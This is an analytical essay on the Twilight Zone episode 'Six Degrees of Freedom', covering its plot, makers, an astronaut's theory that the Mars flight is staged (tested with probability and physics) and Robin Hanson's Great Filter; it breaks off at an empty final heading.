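# The Twilight Zone (2019), "Six Degrees of Freedom"

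## What happens in the episode, and who made it?

"Six Degrees of Freedom" is the sixth episode of the first season of *The Twilight Zone* (2019), a revival of the anthology series that Rod Serling created in 1959. Jordan Peele narrates the revival and is one of its producers. The streaming service CBS All Access released the episode on 2 May 2019. In it, five astronauts take off for Mars just as nuclear war breaks out on Earth. On the way, one of them, Jerry Pierson, decides that they never left the ground, that the ship is a replica, and that people outside it are testing how much the crew can stand. He is wrong, and the crew reach Mars. But the last scene shows that aliens have been watching them and that Pierson, whom his crewmates believe dead, is alive in alien custody.

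The title is a term from mechanics. A rigid object has six degrees of freedom because it can move along three axes and turn about each of them. A motion simulator that reproduces all six can make the people in its cabin feel as if they were flying, and Pierson thinks he is in one of these simulators.

### The voyage

The story begins in a near future when environmental damage and political unrest have made leaving Earth look attractive. The spacecraft *Bradbury*, named after the author of *The Martian Chronicles*, is meant to carry the first people to Mars to prepare for a colony. Alexa Brandt commands the crew of five, and Casey Donlin is the pilot. Rei Tanaka is the flight engineer, Katherine Langford is the doctor, and Pierson is the mission specialist. They have trained together for about four years, and some have given up marriages to do it.

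Minutes before launch, Brandt briefly cuts the link to the ground and plays a song, "Family" by the Interrupters, over the speakers. The crew are still singing when they hear someone on the radio calling a halt. Missiles are on their way. Accounts differ on who fired them. Walker (2019), in *‘Twilight Zone’ Episode 6 Recap*, mentions five missiles from North Korea. In What to Watch's *'Six Degrees of Freedom' boldly takes 'The Twilight Zone' where many have gone before*, both Russia and North Korea are attacking, Seattle and Los Angeles have already been destroyed, and 45 American missiles are heading the other way. The Workprint's *‘The Twilight Zone’ review* also names both countries, so Walker's account is probably just abbreviated. In all three accounts, one missile is heading straight for the launch site.

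The ground staff are fleeing and want the crew to leave too. Pierson points out that the crew would be "vaporized by the 25th floor" on the way down. Brandt calls a vote. According to Show Snob, Donlin, Langford and Pierson vote to launch, only Tanaka resists, and Brandt gives the order. The ship switches to its own power and launches without help from the ground.

Almost immediately, the crew face a second decision. They have about ten minutes to choose between staying in orbit and going on to Mars. If they return to Earth, they will drown unless someone rescues them, because the ship can only land in water. If they stay in orbit, they may run out of food, or run out of fuel and burn up on re-entry. If they head for Mars, nobody else will be able to repair anything that breaks.

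The choice also determines what the crew can see. A radiation shield covers the ship's one large window, above the commander's seat. Pierson explains that they could open the shield if they stayed in orbit, but not if they go to Mars. If they go on, they leave without seeing for themselves what happened to Earth, and they spend the whole trip relying on outside cameras that show very little. What to Watch finds it absurd that the first crewed ship to another planet would have such poor cameras. It is absurd as engineering, but the plot needs the crew to have no direct view outside the ship until the landing.

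Pierson settles the decision with a quiet speech about the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. The others also consider the years they have put in and the hope that people on Mars might give any survivors. Tanaka objects and is overruled again. Small rocket satellites on tethers then set the ship spinning, which presses the crew to the floor much as gravity would. They are briefly weightless, then walk about normally.

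Accounts of the episode disagree about how long the trip takes. Walker gives 218 days and then, a paragraph later, 230. *Six Degrees of Freedom*, the episode's page on the fan-written encyclopedia Fandom, also gives 230. TV Obsessive's *The Twilight Zone* (2019) gives "200-plus", The Workprint says nearly a year, and Joy, in *The Twilight Zone*, says more than 300 days. The two exact figures look more trustworthy than the loose ones, but these accounts offer no way to choose between 218 and 230.

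The crew spend most of the first weeks grieving. Tanaka keeps calling home and getting her family's answering machine. The working phones raise hopes until Pierson explains that the bombs were of a type that kills people but leaves most infrastructure standing. Brandt forbids more calls, arguing that the crew have to accept that everyone is dead, but later she slips into the control room and tries a call herself. The crew also pick up a broadcast and think they have found a survivor, but it is old television. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *The Twilight Zone’s “Six Degrees of Freedom” fails to fly…* (2019) objects that this could not happen, because a signal from the 1950s would have passed Mars within minutes and left the solar system decades ago. The error seems more like a mistake by the writers than a deliberate clue, since no character remarks on it.

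Then Brandt catches Tanaka and Donlin having sex. She objects because the crew have a fixed stock of food and no prospect of more, and a pregnancy would make it run out sooner. Langford and Pierson take her side, and Tanaka takes it badly. Brandt is also close to breaking down, and at her lowest she calls the voyage "a slow suicide mission". Langford, recently divorced, offers to be the mother of the crew until the commander recovers. Vulture's *The Twilight Zone* notes that the crew never all turn on each other, though viewers who know the genre will expect the friction to end in violence.

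Surprisingly, Tanaka organises Brandt's birthday party, with a makeshift cake and a home-made slide whistle, and the crew sing "California Dreamin'". Walker dates the party to "Day 76", which sounds early in the voyage, but What to Watch puts it a little over two months before arrival. They can both be right if the number on the screen counts down to the landing, as TV Obsessive's mention of a countdown suggests. If so, the crew have been travelling for about five months when Langford, who has kept everyone else going, breaks down during the song.

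Pierson says he has news that will cheer her up. He has spent months filling a notebook with measurements, and he announces that the war, the launch and the flight are all fake. Before he can finish, the ship's computer warns of a solar flare, and the others run for the shielded cockpit. Pierson refuses to follow. He opens the airlock to prove his point, and the others do not see him again.

The four remaining crew members mourn Pierson and get along better than before, but they still have doubts, even Brandt. Donlin jokes that Pierson should knock twice if he is on the other side of the wall. The ship lands, and the window shield opens to reveal red, dusty mountains under a bright sky. The camera pulls back to show more of Mars rather than the edge of a film set. The episode then cuts to Pierson, naked and covered in slime, listening to voices that are not human.

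### The ship's computer

The computer's name is TINA, short for Transport Information Network Artificial Intelligence Unit. It monitors the ship, runs the systems, and takes over the launch once the ground staff have gone. It also wishes Brandt a happy birthday. With Earth silent, nobody can send it updates, which adds to the risk of going on to Mars.

The computer TINA never behaves like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew, although What to Watch's reviewer expected it to as soon as it appeared. It comes closest during Pierson's speech, when the consoles throw sparks and the alarms get louder the longer he talks. What to Watch describes TINA as growing "ornery", but a flare is on its way, and TINA's warning sends the other four to safety. Pierson thinks the flare is staged, so he has reason to hear the alarm as an attempt to silence him. He also believes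 he once briefly saw a figure on one of TINA's screens, but neither this nor the alarm makes the computer his enemy.

The computer's name is also a false clue for viewers who know the old series, because it recalls Talky Tina, the toy that murders a man in "Living Doll" (1963). The company behind the Mars mission, Whipple, comes from a 1964 episode about a factory owner who replaces his whole workforce with machines. Viewers who catch both references will suspect the computer, but it works properly.

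### The makers

Belgian director Jakob Verbruggen directed the episode. He had already made "Men Against Fire" for *Black Mirror*, another anthology of unsettling near-future stories. Heather Anne Campbell, who came from improvised comedy, and Glen Morgan, who came from *The X-Files*, wrote the script. Morgan included a joke at his own expense, in which one of the astronauts remembers loving a show about marines fighting aliens in space. The description fits *Space: Above and Beyond*, a series Morgan co-created in the 1990s that lasted one season.

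CBS announced the five leads in January 2019, in Paramount Press Express' *“The Twilight Zone” Enlists DeWanda Wise and Jessica Williams* (2019). Wise, then the star of Netflix's *She's Gotta Have It*, plays Brandt, and Williams, a former correspondent on *The Daily Show*, plays Tanaka. Jonathan Whitesell plays Donlin, Lucinda Dryzek plays Langford and Jefferson White plays Pierson. Joyce Kurtz voices TINA. The producers shot the whole season in Vancouver between October 2018 and March 2019. Nearly all of this episode takes place on one set, a ship of four or five areas with almost no walls between them, and TV Obsessive thought the episode would have worked as well on a bare stage. It runs 54 minutes according to TheTVDB's *Six Degrees of Freedom* (2020), about twice the length of a typical Serling episode.

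White arrived in Vancouver straight from five months on the western series *Yellowstone*. In *From stage to screen* (2019), a profile by Iowa State University, where he studied, he discusses the difficulty of acting grief. He says that a stage actor has spent an hour with the loved one before the death, but in television "they call action, and suddenly your loved one is dead." He was speaking of television in general, but this episode's cast faced an extreme form of the problem because their characters lose everyone they know in the opening scenes.

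Campbell thinks the characters' reaction to that loss determines what kind of story it is. In a Den of Geek interview given when her next episode came out, she imagined an astronaut who hears that the world has blown up and laments the loss of his car. She said that would be a comedy sketch, but if he reacts with sadness and horror, the same premise becomes a *Twilight Zone* episode. Her remark helps explain why the script spends so long on phone calls and dinners before anything strange happens. It also matters for Pierson, because his theory is the only idea anyone aboard has that would bring the dead back.

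Morgan's comment on the season suggests the same. In *Executive producer Glen Morgan explains the politics of the new Twilight Zone*, he told Britt that one theme ran through all ten episodes: "What's real? What's actually happening? What's the truth and what's a lie?" He was discussing "A Traveler", the fourth episode, which he wrote alone. In it, a police sergeant lets a stranger use her because his lie suits her, and Morgan's moral was that nobody should believe a lie merely because it helps their own side. He did not apply this to Pierson, but it fits him, since Pierson has every reason to want the war to be a fiction. Unlike the sergeant, though, Pierson works out the story himself, with a notebook.

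### Three things "simulation" can mean

Writers on the episode use the word "simulation" freely, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Pierson means that the ship is a replica on Earth, and that the astronauts are ordinary people with ordinary bodies whom others are deceiving to see how they hold up (the staged-flight theory). What to Watch and Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek both mention the 2014 miniseries *Ascension*, which is built on the same idea. Its characters believe they are on a starship but have never left the ground. If Pierson is right, there was no war, and the crew's families are at home and well.

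The simulation hypothesis is the much larger claim that our whole world, including us, is the product of a computer. Nobody could leave such a world through an airlock, because they would be part of the computation too. Pierson never argues for this, although Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek jokes that he thinks they are all in "the matrix". The idea comes up because of the final scene. An essay on Ray Bradbury's influence, Den of Geek's *The Twilight Zone*, describes the ending as a strong hint that everyone may be living in a simulation, but also raises the possibility that this reading is too obvious.

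Alternatively, the voyage may be real and someone may be watching the crew. In that case the war happened, the ship flew to the real Mars, and the astronauts are wrong only in thinking they are alone. Den of Geek's *The Twilight Zone Episode 6 Review* distinguishes Pierson's idea, a test run by commanders on Earth, from this one, in which aliens watch to see whether humans can get that far. The Workprint combines the two when it concludes that the crew were "in some sort of simulation or they were being tested".

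Pierson is the only person aboard who is convinced that the ship is a mock-up. The others only joke about the idea and hope a little that it is true, and they never have to stake anything on it. Pierson stakes his life, because the airlock opens onto a hangar floor and technicians if he is right, and onto a vacuum if the ship is on its way to Mars.

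## Why does one astronaut decide the flight is staged, and is his reasoning sound?

Pierson is suspicious from early in the voyage. Over dinner he keeps bringing up *The War of the Worlds*, the 1938 radio play in which Martians land in New Jersey, because some people who tuned in late mistook it for news. The comparison is fair because the crew also learned of a catastrophe from a loudspeaker and have no window through which to check it. Bryant (2019), in *“The Twilight Zone” (2019)*, also recalls the others rolling their eyes when Pierson tells them that tomatoes may taste real in their reality but not in his.

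By Brandt's birthday, the astronaut has worked out his full theory that the flight is staged. According to Walker's *‘Twilight Zone’ Episode 6 Recap*, he believes the test is meant to measure morale and mental durability on a trip to Mars. His main points are that an attack just before launch was wildly improbable, that the toilet has no crystals in it, that a pen once floated, that a figure appeared on a screen, and that the simulator can account for the brief weightlessness after launch.

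Vulture credits Pierson for his reasoning and describes his breakdown as the result of scientific inquiry. He did collect data for months, but according to What to Watch his doubts began as the crew boarded, so he had the suspicion first and then looked for support. Someone who makes 200 checks, each with a 1% chance of an odd result for some mundane reason, should expect about two odd results. It is hard to judge how much a few odd results support Pierson's theory without knowing how many of his checks came out normal.

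### The odds of an attack

Pierson puts the odds against a North Korean missile launch 20 minutes before the crew's own launch at 735.6 billion to one, and concludes that they probably never left the ground. The figure alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because it is only an estimate of how unlikely the attack would be if the flight were real. He also needs to know how likely a secret staged flight was in the first place, and how likely its organisers were to include this particular emergency.

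Bayes' rule combines these numbers by multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Nobody knows the right inputs, so the following ones are only illustrative. Suppose the chance that a crew like this one is on a secret staged flight is one in a million, and that one such flight in a hundred would feature a missile attack just before launch. If Pierson's figure were right, the likelihood ratio would be 735.6 billion divided by 100, or about 7.4 billion. Multiplying that by one in a million would give odds of about 7,400 to 1 that the flight is staged, so he would have a strong case.

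The figure of 1 in 735.6 billion is almost certainly wrong. An event with that chance of happening in any 20-minute window happens about once in 28 million years, which is far too optimistic for nuclear war, particularly in a story where political unrest is one of the reasons for going to Mars. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance that it starts in a given 20-minute window is about 1 in 2.6 million. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 26,000, and the odds become about 38 to 1 against staging.

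The answer depends heavily on the guesses. With the other inputs unchanged, the two explanations are equally likely if nuclear war starts about once in 3,800 years. They are also equally likely if the risk of war stays at 1% but the starting chance of a secret staged flight is 1 in 26,000, which is not a ridiculous number. So the coincidence is evidence for Pierson's theory, but far weaker evidence than he thinks.

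His argument weakens further if the attack and the launch were connected. Show Snob's *The Twilight Zone s1 e6 recap* (2019) describes one of the missiles as heading right for the crew. An enemy that targets a spaceport may also have chosen the day, either to stop the launch or because everyone important was watching it. If there is a 1% chance of war that year, and a 1% chance that the enemy would time such a war to the launch, the coincidence has a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and the odds against staging rise to about 10,000 to 1.

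Pierson's argument also has a gap that better numbers wouldn't fill, because his odds are at most a reason to doubt the war, not the flight. False reports of an attack do occur. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii sent out a missile alert by mistake and took 38 minutes to correct it. A mistake wouldn't explain months of silence from the ground, but a deliberate deception would. An agency ruthless enough to fake a nuclear war could do so to a crew who really were on their way to Mars. That would explain the coincidence as well as Pierson's theory does, and the weightlessness much better.

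### The crystals, the pen and the figure

According to The Workprint, the ship's cleaning system should have left crystals around the rim of the toilet. If a real flight would reliably produce them and a replica wouldn't, their absence supports Pierson's conclusion. But it is hard to see why the system would behave so differently in the two places, since the real ship spins to give its crew artificial gravity. He may also have looked too soon. Another person can at least check for the crystals, and Langford later does.

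The pen is worse evidence. Pierson saw it hang in the air for a moment, which shouldn't happen on the *Bradbury* once the ship is spinning. A pen released in a spinning ship moves in a straight line until the curved floor meets it, so it appears to the crew to fall. It could hang there only if the spin faltered or the pen was very close to the axis. But it couldn't hang at all in a room on Earth, so it fits Pierson's theory even less well than the official story, and he hasn't considered this. He might have imagined it, but he could have done that in either place, so the pen still counts against his theory.

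The figure on the screen is weak evidence that the flight is staged. It appeared for about a second, and a frightened, grieving man could mistake a reflection for a face. If it was a person, somebody has a link to the ship's screens, which would be evidence that someone is watching the crew but wouldn't show where the ship is.

### Can a motion simulator make people float?

A motion simulator works because the balance organs in the inner ear respond to acceleration and tilt but not to steady speed, so the machine only has to reproduce changes in motion. When the craft on the screen speeds up, six powered legs push the cabin forward for an instant, then ease it back to the centre too slowly for the passengers to notice. To simulate longer acceleration, the legs tip the cabin backwards while the picture stays level. The passengers' weight presses them into their seats, and they mistake the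 pressure for acceleration.

Tilting a cabin redirects the crew's weight but can't remove it or press them into their seats with more than their normal weight. Rocket launches commonly subject a crew to about three times their normal weight, so Pierson's simulator would have trouble reproducing the launch as well as the floating.

People float when they and their surroundings fall together. Gravity at the height of the International Space Station is still about 90% as strong as it is on the ground, but astronauts float there because the station is constantly falling around the Earth. Getting the same effect on the ground requires dropping the whole room. The distance it falls in metres is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, so a one-metre drop gives under half a second of weightlessness, and ten seconds needs a drop of about 490 metres. Throwing the room upwards first would reduce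 the height needed for ten seconds to about 123 metres. NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator in California, one of the largest motion simulators in the world, moves its cab through about 18 metres. A free fall over that distance would take less than two seconds and leave no room to brake.

An aircraft flying in an arc can make everyone on board weightless for longer, about 25 seconds, but Pierson doesn't suggest that the replica is in an aircraft. His theory would therefore require that somebody drugged all five crew members or otherwise tricked them into thinking they had floated. If we generously give that a one-in-a-million chance, the earlier odds of 38 to 1 against staging become 38 million to 1. The crew's experience of floating is the strongest evidence against his theory, yet he cites it himself as something the theory explains.

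### Crews who really did stay on the ground

Space agencies do run long practice missions on Earth. In Mars-500, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow, from June 2010 to November 2011. NASA's CHAPEA missions put four volunteers at a time in a mock Mars base in Houston. The first crew stayed for 378 days and came out in July 2024. A second crew went in on 19 October 2025, and NASA planned to end their stay on 31 October 2026.

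All of these people knew where they were. The organisers delayed their messages to imitate the distance to Mars, but they didn't try to fake weightlessness, and nobody told the volunteers that their families were dead. An agency can therefore learn a good deal about morale without deceiving anyone, which makes a secret test less likely. But volunteers know that help is nearby, so an agency can't learn much from them about how a crew with no hope of rescue would behave. Learning that would be the best motive Pierson could suggest for the people he thinks are running the test.

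The nearest real case to what he imagines is *Space Cadets*, a television hoax that the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed in December 2005. Its contestants believed that they were training at a cosmonaut base in Russia and that some of them then went into orbit for five days. They were in Suffolk the whole time. The producers soundproofed the building that held the spaceship so that the bells of a local church wouldn't expose the hoax, the New Statesman recalls. The ship was a wooden replica, with computer-generated pictures of the Earth on a screen outside.

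The producers explained the lack of weightlessness by telling the contestants that they would only be going into "near space", where gravity is 30% weaker, and that generators on the ship would make up the difference. *Oh Those Silly Brits*, a post on NASA Watch, an independent website about NASA, questioned how anyone could orbit in "near space". In a newspaper report that NASA Watch quoted, one contestant comes close to the truth when he says "It feels like we're still on the ground!" while the captain waits for the generators to warm up.

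The hoax survived even when the engine noise failed at the supposed moment of launch, because a contestant decided that the cabin must have excellent soundproofing. He made Pierson's mistake in reverse by explaining an oddity in a way that fit his belief that he was flying. Charlie Skelton, an actor the producers had planted among the crew, found it easier to go along with the illusion. He later described himself as "30% convinced, despite everything I know, that I am actually in space".

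People have staged a spaceflight in secret, so a starting chance of one in a million may be too low. But the producers of *Space Cadets* picked suggestible people and had to fool them for weeks rather than months, with a supposed flight of only five days. Pierson's crewmates include a flight engineer and a pilot with about four years of training, and by the birthday they have been aboard for months. The *Bradbury* does have a better explanation for its gravity than the "near space" of *Space Cadets*, because spinning a ship would hold the crew to the floor. A hoaxer would need to fake only the brief weightlessness before the spin began, but the physics above rules out even that.

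Viewers have less reason than the crew to start with odds of one in a million that the flight is staged. Vulture compares Pierson's theory to "Where Is Everybody?", the first episode of the 1959 series, in which a man alone in an empty town turns out to be a trainee astronaut in an isolation test. TV Obsessive compares the covered window to "I Shot an Arrow Into the Air", whose astronauts think they have crashed on another world but are on Earth. Anyone who has seen both episodes will give Pierson's theory much better odds than it deserves within the story.

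### The television signal

The best evidence for Pierson's theory may be the old television broadcast that the crew mistook for a survivor, though he doesn't seem to use it. The reviewer at Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek objected that such a signal would be long gone, and says that hearing it would have made him side with Pierson "in no time". Den of Geek also connects the broadcast with Pierson's talk of *The War of the Worlds*, but The Workprint doesn't include the broadcast among the points it lists from his speech.

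The old programme the crew receives favours staging, because somebody in a control room could easily play them a tape. But the reviewer doesn't consider that it could be a recent broadcast. The bombs left most infrastructure standing, so an automatic station could still be showing repeats, which would reach the ship within minutes. The signal would be strange on a real flight, but not impossible. Pierson should still have raised it, because it is better evidence than the pen.

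### The airlock

*Space Cadets* ended with the producers preparing the contestants for a spacewalk, then opening the door onto a studio floor where friends and family were waiting. Pierson expects more or less the same thing when he heads for the airlock.

The solar flare that interrupts his speech makes him surer that the flight is staged, and he has some reason to be. Suppose that a dangerous flare comes once in a 230-day voyage and that his speech takes ten minutes. The chance that the two coincide is about 1 in 33,000. If people running a test would fake an emergency to silence him one time in ten, the interruption is about 3,300 times as likely if the flight is staged as if it is real. This reduces the odds against staging from 38 million to 1 to about 11,500 to 1. Staging remains unlikely because coincidences can't easily outweigh an event that couldn't have happened on the ground.

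Den of Geek's essay on Ray Bradbury compares the scene to "No Particular Night or Morning", a story in which a man leaves a spaceship by the airlock because he is fairly sure that everything is fake. Bradbury doesn't reveal whether the man was right. Pierson's belief is easier to test because he claims that there is a hangar behind the door. Opening the door would settle the question for him, but if there is a vacuum outside, he will lose consciousness in about 15 seconds and die soon afterwards.

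His test is almost useless to anyone else, including Langford, whom he set out to comfort. The other four are strapped into the closed cockpit, and even the audience doesn't see what becomes of him, as What to Watch notes. His crewmates will never hear from him again if he dies, and they won't if he walks out into a hangar either, because the people staging the flight have every reason to keep him quiet.

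If the flare is real, he risks the lives of the other four as well as his own, because his refusal to take his seat delays the heat shield, their only protection. In Fandom's summary, the crew plead with him to sit down so that they can raise it, and they finally have to raise it without him. Bryant points out that he goes out without a spacesuit. In a suit, he could have tested his theory just as well and survived being wrong. Even if he had trusted his own figure and put the odds at 7,400 to 1 in his favour, he had no reason to leave it off. He also had no reason to go out during the flare, since a hangar would still be there the next day.

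He also had safer tests. He could have left a sealed, half-full bag of air in the airlock, opened the outer door by remote control, and watched through the inner door's window, if it has one, to see whether the bag swelled. He could have asked Brandt to open the window shield for a few seconds on a quiet day, which would have added very little to the crew's radiation dose. A screen outside could still have fooled him. The ship's cameras could not have settled the question, because whoever controls the ship could also control the pictures. Tanaka's calls home were a partial test. Each million kilometres from Earth adds nearly seven seconds to the wait for a reply, so an answering machine that picked up at once after weeks of travel would have been strong evidence for staging. A long wait would have shown little, since the organisers of Mars-500 faked delays.

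Pierson's best test would have been to drop a pen. In a spinning ship, a dropped object lands to one side of the point directly below where it was released. If the floor is 50 metres from the axis of rotation and the crew feel their normal weight, a pen dropped from two metres will land about 40 centimetres to the side. In a room on Earth, it will land less than a tenth of a millimetre off. Pierson could have done this at the party in front of everyone, and the people he suspected of running the simulator could not have faked the result in a stationary building.

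### Langford looks for the crystals

After Pierson has gone, Langford repeats one of his checks, which he might have asked somebody to do months earlier. She runs her own hand around the toilet and comes out with a handful of crystals. Walker calls this proof that the voyage is real, and in Fandom's summary the crew likewise find proof that Pierson was wrong.

That is too strong. Pierson had just told anyone who might be listening which detail the replica lacked, and the other four then shut themselves in the cockpit to wait out the flare. If the ship was a replica, a technician could have heard him and planted some crystals while they were in there. Suppose a real flight would show crystals by then nine times in ten, and hidden controllers would plant them half the time. Langford's discovery of the crystals then favours a real flight by less than two to one.

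The possibility that the crystals were planted does little to support Pierson's theory, however. The easier it was to plant them, the harder it is to explain why controllers who had gone to the trouble of faking a nuclear war went months without planting any. Langford has good grounds for thinking Pierson was wrong, but they come mostly from the weightlessness she felt herself, and she would have learned more by dropping a pen.

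## Who is watching the crew, and is the voyage a simulation?

The four remaining astronauts land without knowing what happened to Pierson. Brandt looks out at the red mountains and says they have made it "through the Great Filter". The picture then breaks up into blurred images, and a naked man covered in slime appears in what Walker's *‘Twilight Zone’ Episode 6 Recap* calls "a mysterious sort of void".

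An offscreen speaker says, in a subtitled alien language, that humans have done better than expected and passed through the Great Filter, which most life never does, although it took the near destruction of their planet. "This one discovered we were watching," the speaker adds, and the camera shows Pierson. The aliens find this impressive and "worthy of salvation", and they prepare to make contact. Pierson looks amazed in Walker's account and smiles in Fandom's.

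It's unclear whom the aliens mean to save. The words come right after the remark about Pierson, so they could apply only to him, but Fandom thinks they refer to humanity and Vulture thinks they refer to the crew. TV Obsessive expects the aliens to contact Earth. Peele's closing narration suggests they will contact the crew on Mars instead, because he says the crew are "about to find out" that they couldn't trust their own eyes, and the aliens are the most likely to tell them.

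### What is left of Pierson's theory

Some of the claims in Pierson's theory still hold after the last scene. He was right that somebody was watching the crew, and the aliens credit him with discovering this, although he was wrong about the species. The figure he saw on a screen may well have been one of the aliens, though nobody confirms it.

Pierson was partly right that the voyage was a test. The aliens have expectations and reach a verdict, and Betancourt, reviewing the episode for Nerds That Geek, describes them as testing mankind's mettle. But they could judge the crew without having arranged the voyage, and nothing they say suggests that they started the war or touched the ship. They wanted to find out whether humans could reach another planet, rather than measure morale, as Pierson believed. He had described that same test to the crew in orbit, months before he came up with his morale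 theory.

He was wrong that the watchers were human and that there was no danger. He survived the airlock because aliens collected him, which he had no reason to expect. It is unclear whether they would have done the same for the other four, since they had just let most of a planet burn.

His remaining claim is that the ship never launched. The crew's arrival on Mars seems to disprove it, but does so only if the Mars they see is real.

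### Did the aliens fake the voyage?

On the simplest reading, the war and the voyage happened as the crew experienced them, while the aliens secretly watched. Another reading is that the aliens produced some or all of these events. According to The Workprint, it is unclear whether the voyage was a simulation or the aliens rescued Pierson from a real one. In Tell-Tale TV's *The Twilight Zone Review*, Lever (2019) complains about the "obtuse way" the ending reveals whether it was all a simulation.

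The aliens' conversation suggests that the voyage is real. They seem to be talking among themselves, so they have little reason to lie. They talk as if war nearly destroyed Earth and humans reached another planet, but if they had faked the war and the landing, they would know that neither was true. They also say that they were watching, which would be an odd way to describe running a simulation. And when the camera pulls back from the ship to show more of Mars, none of the characters is outside to see it, so faking that view would fool none of them.

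The best evidence that the voyage is simulated is Peele's line about the crew's eyes. If Mars is real, it is hard to say what they saw wrongly. They saw Martian mountains because they were on Mars, and they never saw Pierson die because they had shut themselves in the cockpit. The line fits a real voyage only if "eyes" loosely means judgement and the crew's mistake was to think they were alone. In his opening narration, Peele also leaves the matter open by asking whether this is "individual madness or shared nightmare".

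The episode's images are less helpful. Pierson's slime recalls *The Matrix*, whose hero wakes up naked in a pod after a lifetime in a computer-generated world. But Vulture sees a borrowing from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a real astronaut ends up in rooms that unseen aliens have prepared for him. Scrambled images of old space missions and a dying Earth interrupt the episode throughout. They could be glitches in a simulation, the aliens' recordings, or just a stylistic choice by the director.

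The physics that ruled out a human hoax does not rule out an alien one. Aliens who can take a man out of space alive might also be able to make people float, and they could certainly play an old television programme.

The evidence still favors a real voyage. Peele's closing narration is meant to leave the question open, but even it places the answer "somewhere between takeoff and landing", which assumes there was a takeoff. The aliens know what happened, and their remarks make little sense if the voyage was staged. Those remarks would fit a simulation only if the entire world were simulated and the humanity inside it really had nearly destroyed its planet.

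### Hanson's Great Filter

The aliens' verdict depends on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the fact that everything we see in the sky looks dead. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and Hanson expects some of our descendants to spread through space likewise. Even if most of them preferred to stay at home, a few would be enough to start. Within a million years they could be expanding at nearly the speed of light and visibly changing what they reach, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors.

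If anyone else had done this in the part of the universe whose past we can see, we should have noticed. Hanson concludes that at least one step between dead matter and a spreading civilisation must be extremely unlikely. He lists nine:

1. the right star system, including organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
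6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. an explosion of colonisation

The filter has to be enormous because there are about a billion trillion (10²¹) stars, and apparently none has produced such an explosion. Hanson divides the biological part of the path more finely, into about nine hard steps, and adds two more, getting the right planet and humanity not destroying itself. If each of the eleven steps has a 1% chance, a star has a 1 in 10²² chance of completing them all, which is low enough to explain an empty sky.

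The easier it was for life to get as far as us, the harder the remaining steps must be. Hanson therefore thinks that evidence of aliens would probably be bad news, though he suspects that most of the filter consists of biological steps we have already passed.

Pierson's explanation of the filter starts out close to Hanson's. According to Walker, Pierson tells the crew that life is "harder to start, harder to continue". But he then reduces the filter to whether an advanced species can reach another planet before it destroys itself. Bryant similarly defines it as all advanced life destroying itself before it leaves home. For Hanson, that is only one of the places where the filter might be.

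He partly supports Pierson, because he thinks a war could probably wipe out a species only before it had spread across its solar system. But he doubts that war explains much of the silence. He considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes such a disaster. Even then, if every star had a civilisation like ours, 10¹⁵ would survive, and we see none.

### Have four people on Mars passed anything?

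By Hanson's standard, the Mars crew have barely started to expand. He calls an expansion lasting once it is too big for a single disaster to destroy, and one broken air pump could kill the crew. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) describes a civilisation past the filter as "big and visible on astronomical scales".

The crew can't easily grow into a self-sufficient settlement. They have food for a few years at most, too little to raise children on. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that such a settlement on Mars would need at least 110 people. The *Bradbury* carried five because others were supposed to follow.

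Pierson's test also can't explain why we see no other civilisations, because it is too easy to pass. His own crew passed it with minutes to spare, so a slightly luckier species would have reached its neighbouring planet years before its war. If even one civilisation in a thousand managed that, far too many would pass.

The war may not be a filter either, because a real filter would have to end a civilisation for good. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008), which discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's article on Hanson's idea, gives the example of Europe gradually rebuilding after Rome fell to the Goths in 410. Even a thousand years of recovery is short for a civilisation that might last millions. The aliens speak only of "near destruction". If millions of people are still alive on Earth, they may have a better chance of eventually reaching the stars than Brandt's crew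 do.

The verdict makes more sense as a rule about whom the aliens help. A species that reaches another planet gets their attention, which gives it a much better chance of surviving. But then the aliens help decide which species survive. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) mentions a harsher idea from science fiction, in which an older species acts as a "galactic immune system" and destroys any species that tries to spread. The aliens in this episode only wait to see who survives without them.

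### Were the early steps hard at all?

Mills and colleagues mainly ask whether the steps behind us were as unlikely as Hanson supposes. The idea that they were unlikely goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that humans had to get through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

Hanson explains the consequences with a puzzle about locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The attempt nearly always fails. But in the rare cases where it succeeds, the three hardest locks take about 12 to 14 minutes each, however hard they are. The great innovations of life on Earth are also spread fairly evenly, over billions of years. We should expect this if they were all wildly improbable and we live on one of the few planets where they all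 happened.

Mills and colleagues offer another explanation. An innovation can look unique because the other lineages that evolved it died out, or because the first lineage to evolve it kept others from doing so. Some innovations also turn out not to be unique. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned bacteria into permanent photosynthetic parts, a change very similar to one that had seemed to happen only once, more than a billion years ago. Humans may have appeared late because the Earth's surface took that long to become fit for them. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard steps, not to have disproved them.

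Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, still defends the model, but with only two or three hard steps, because he allows for the hundreds of millions of years that an innovation such as oxygen-producing photosynthesis took to transform the planet. He predicts that telescopes may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with an atmosphere like today's.

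If Mills and colleagues are right, Hanson's reasoning implies that more of the filter lies in our future, unless the silence never needed explaining. They point out that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky.

In the episode, the sky seems silent even though the watchers exist, so nobody can safely infer a filter from the silence. The watchers say that most life fails, presumably because they have seen it fail, but "most" could mean 60% or all but one in a trillion.

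### Aliens who watch and wait

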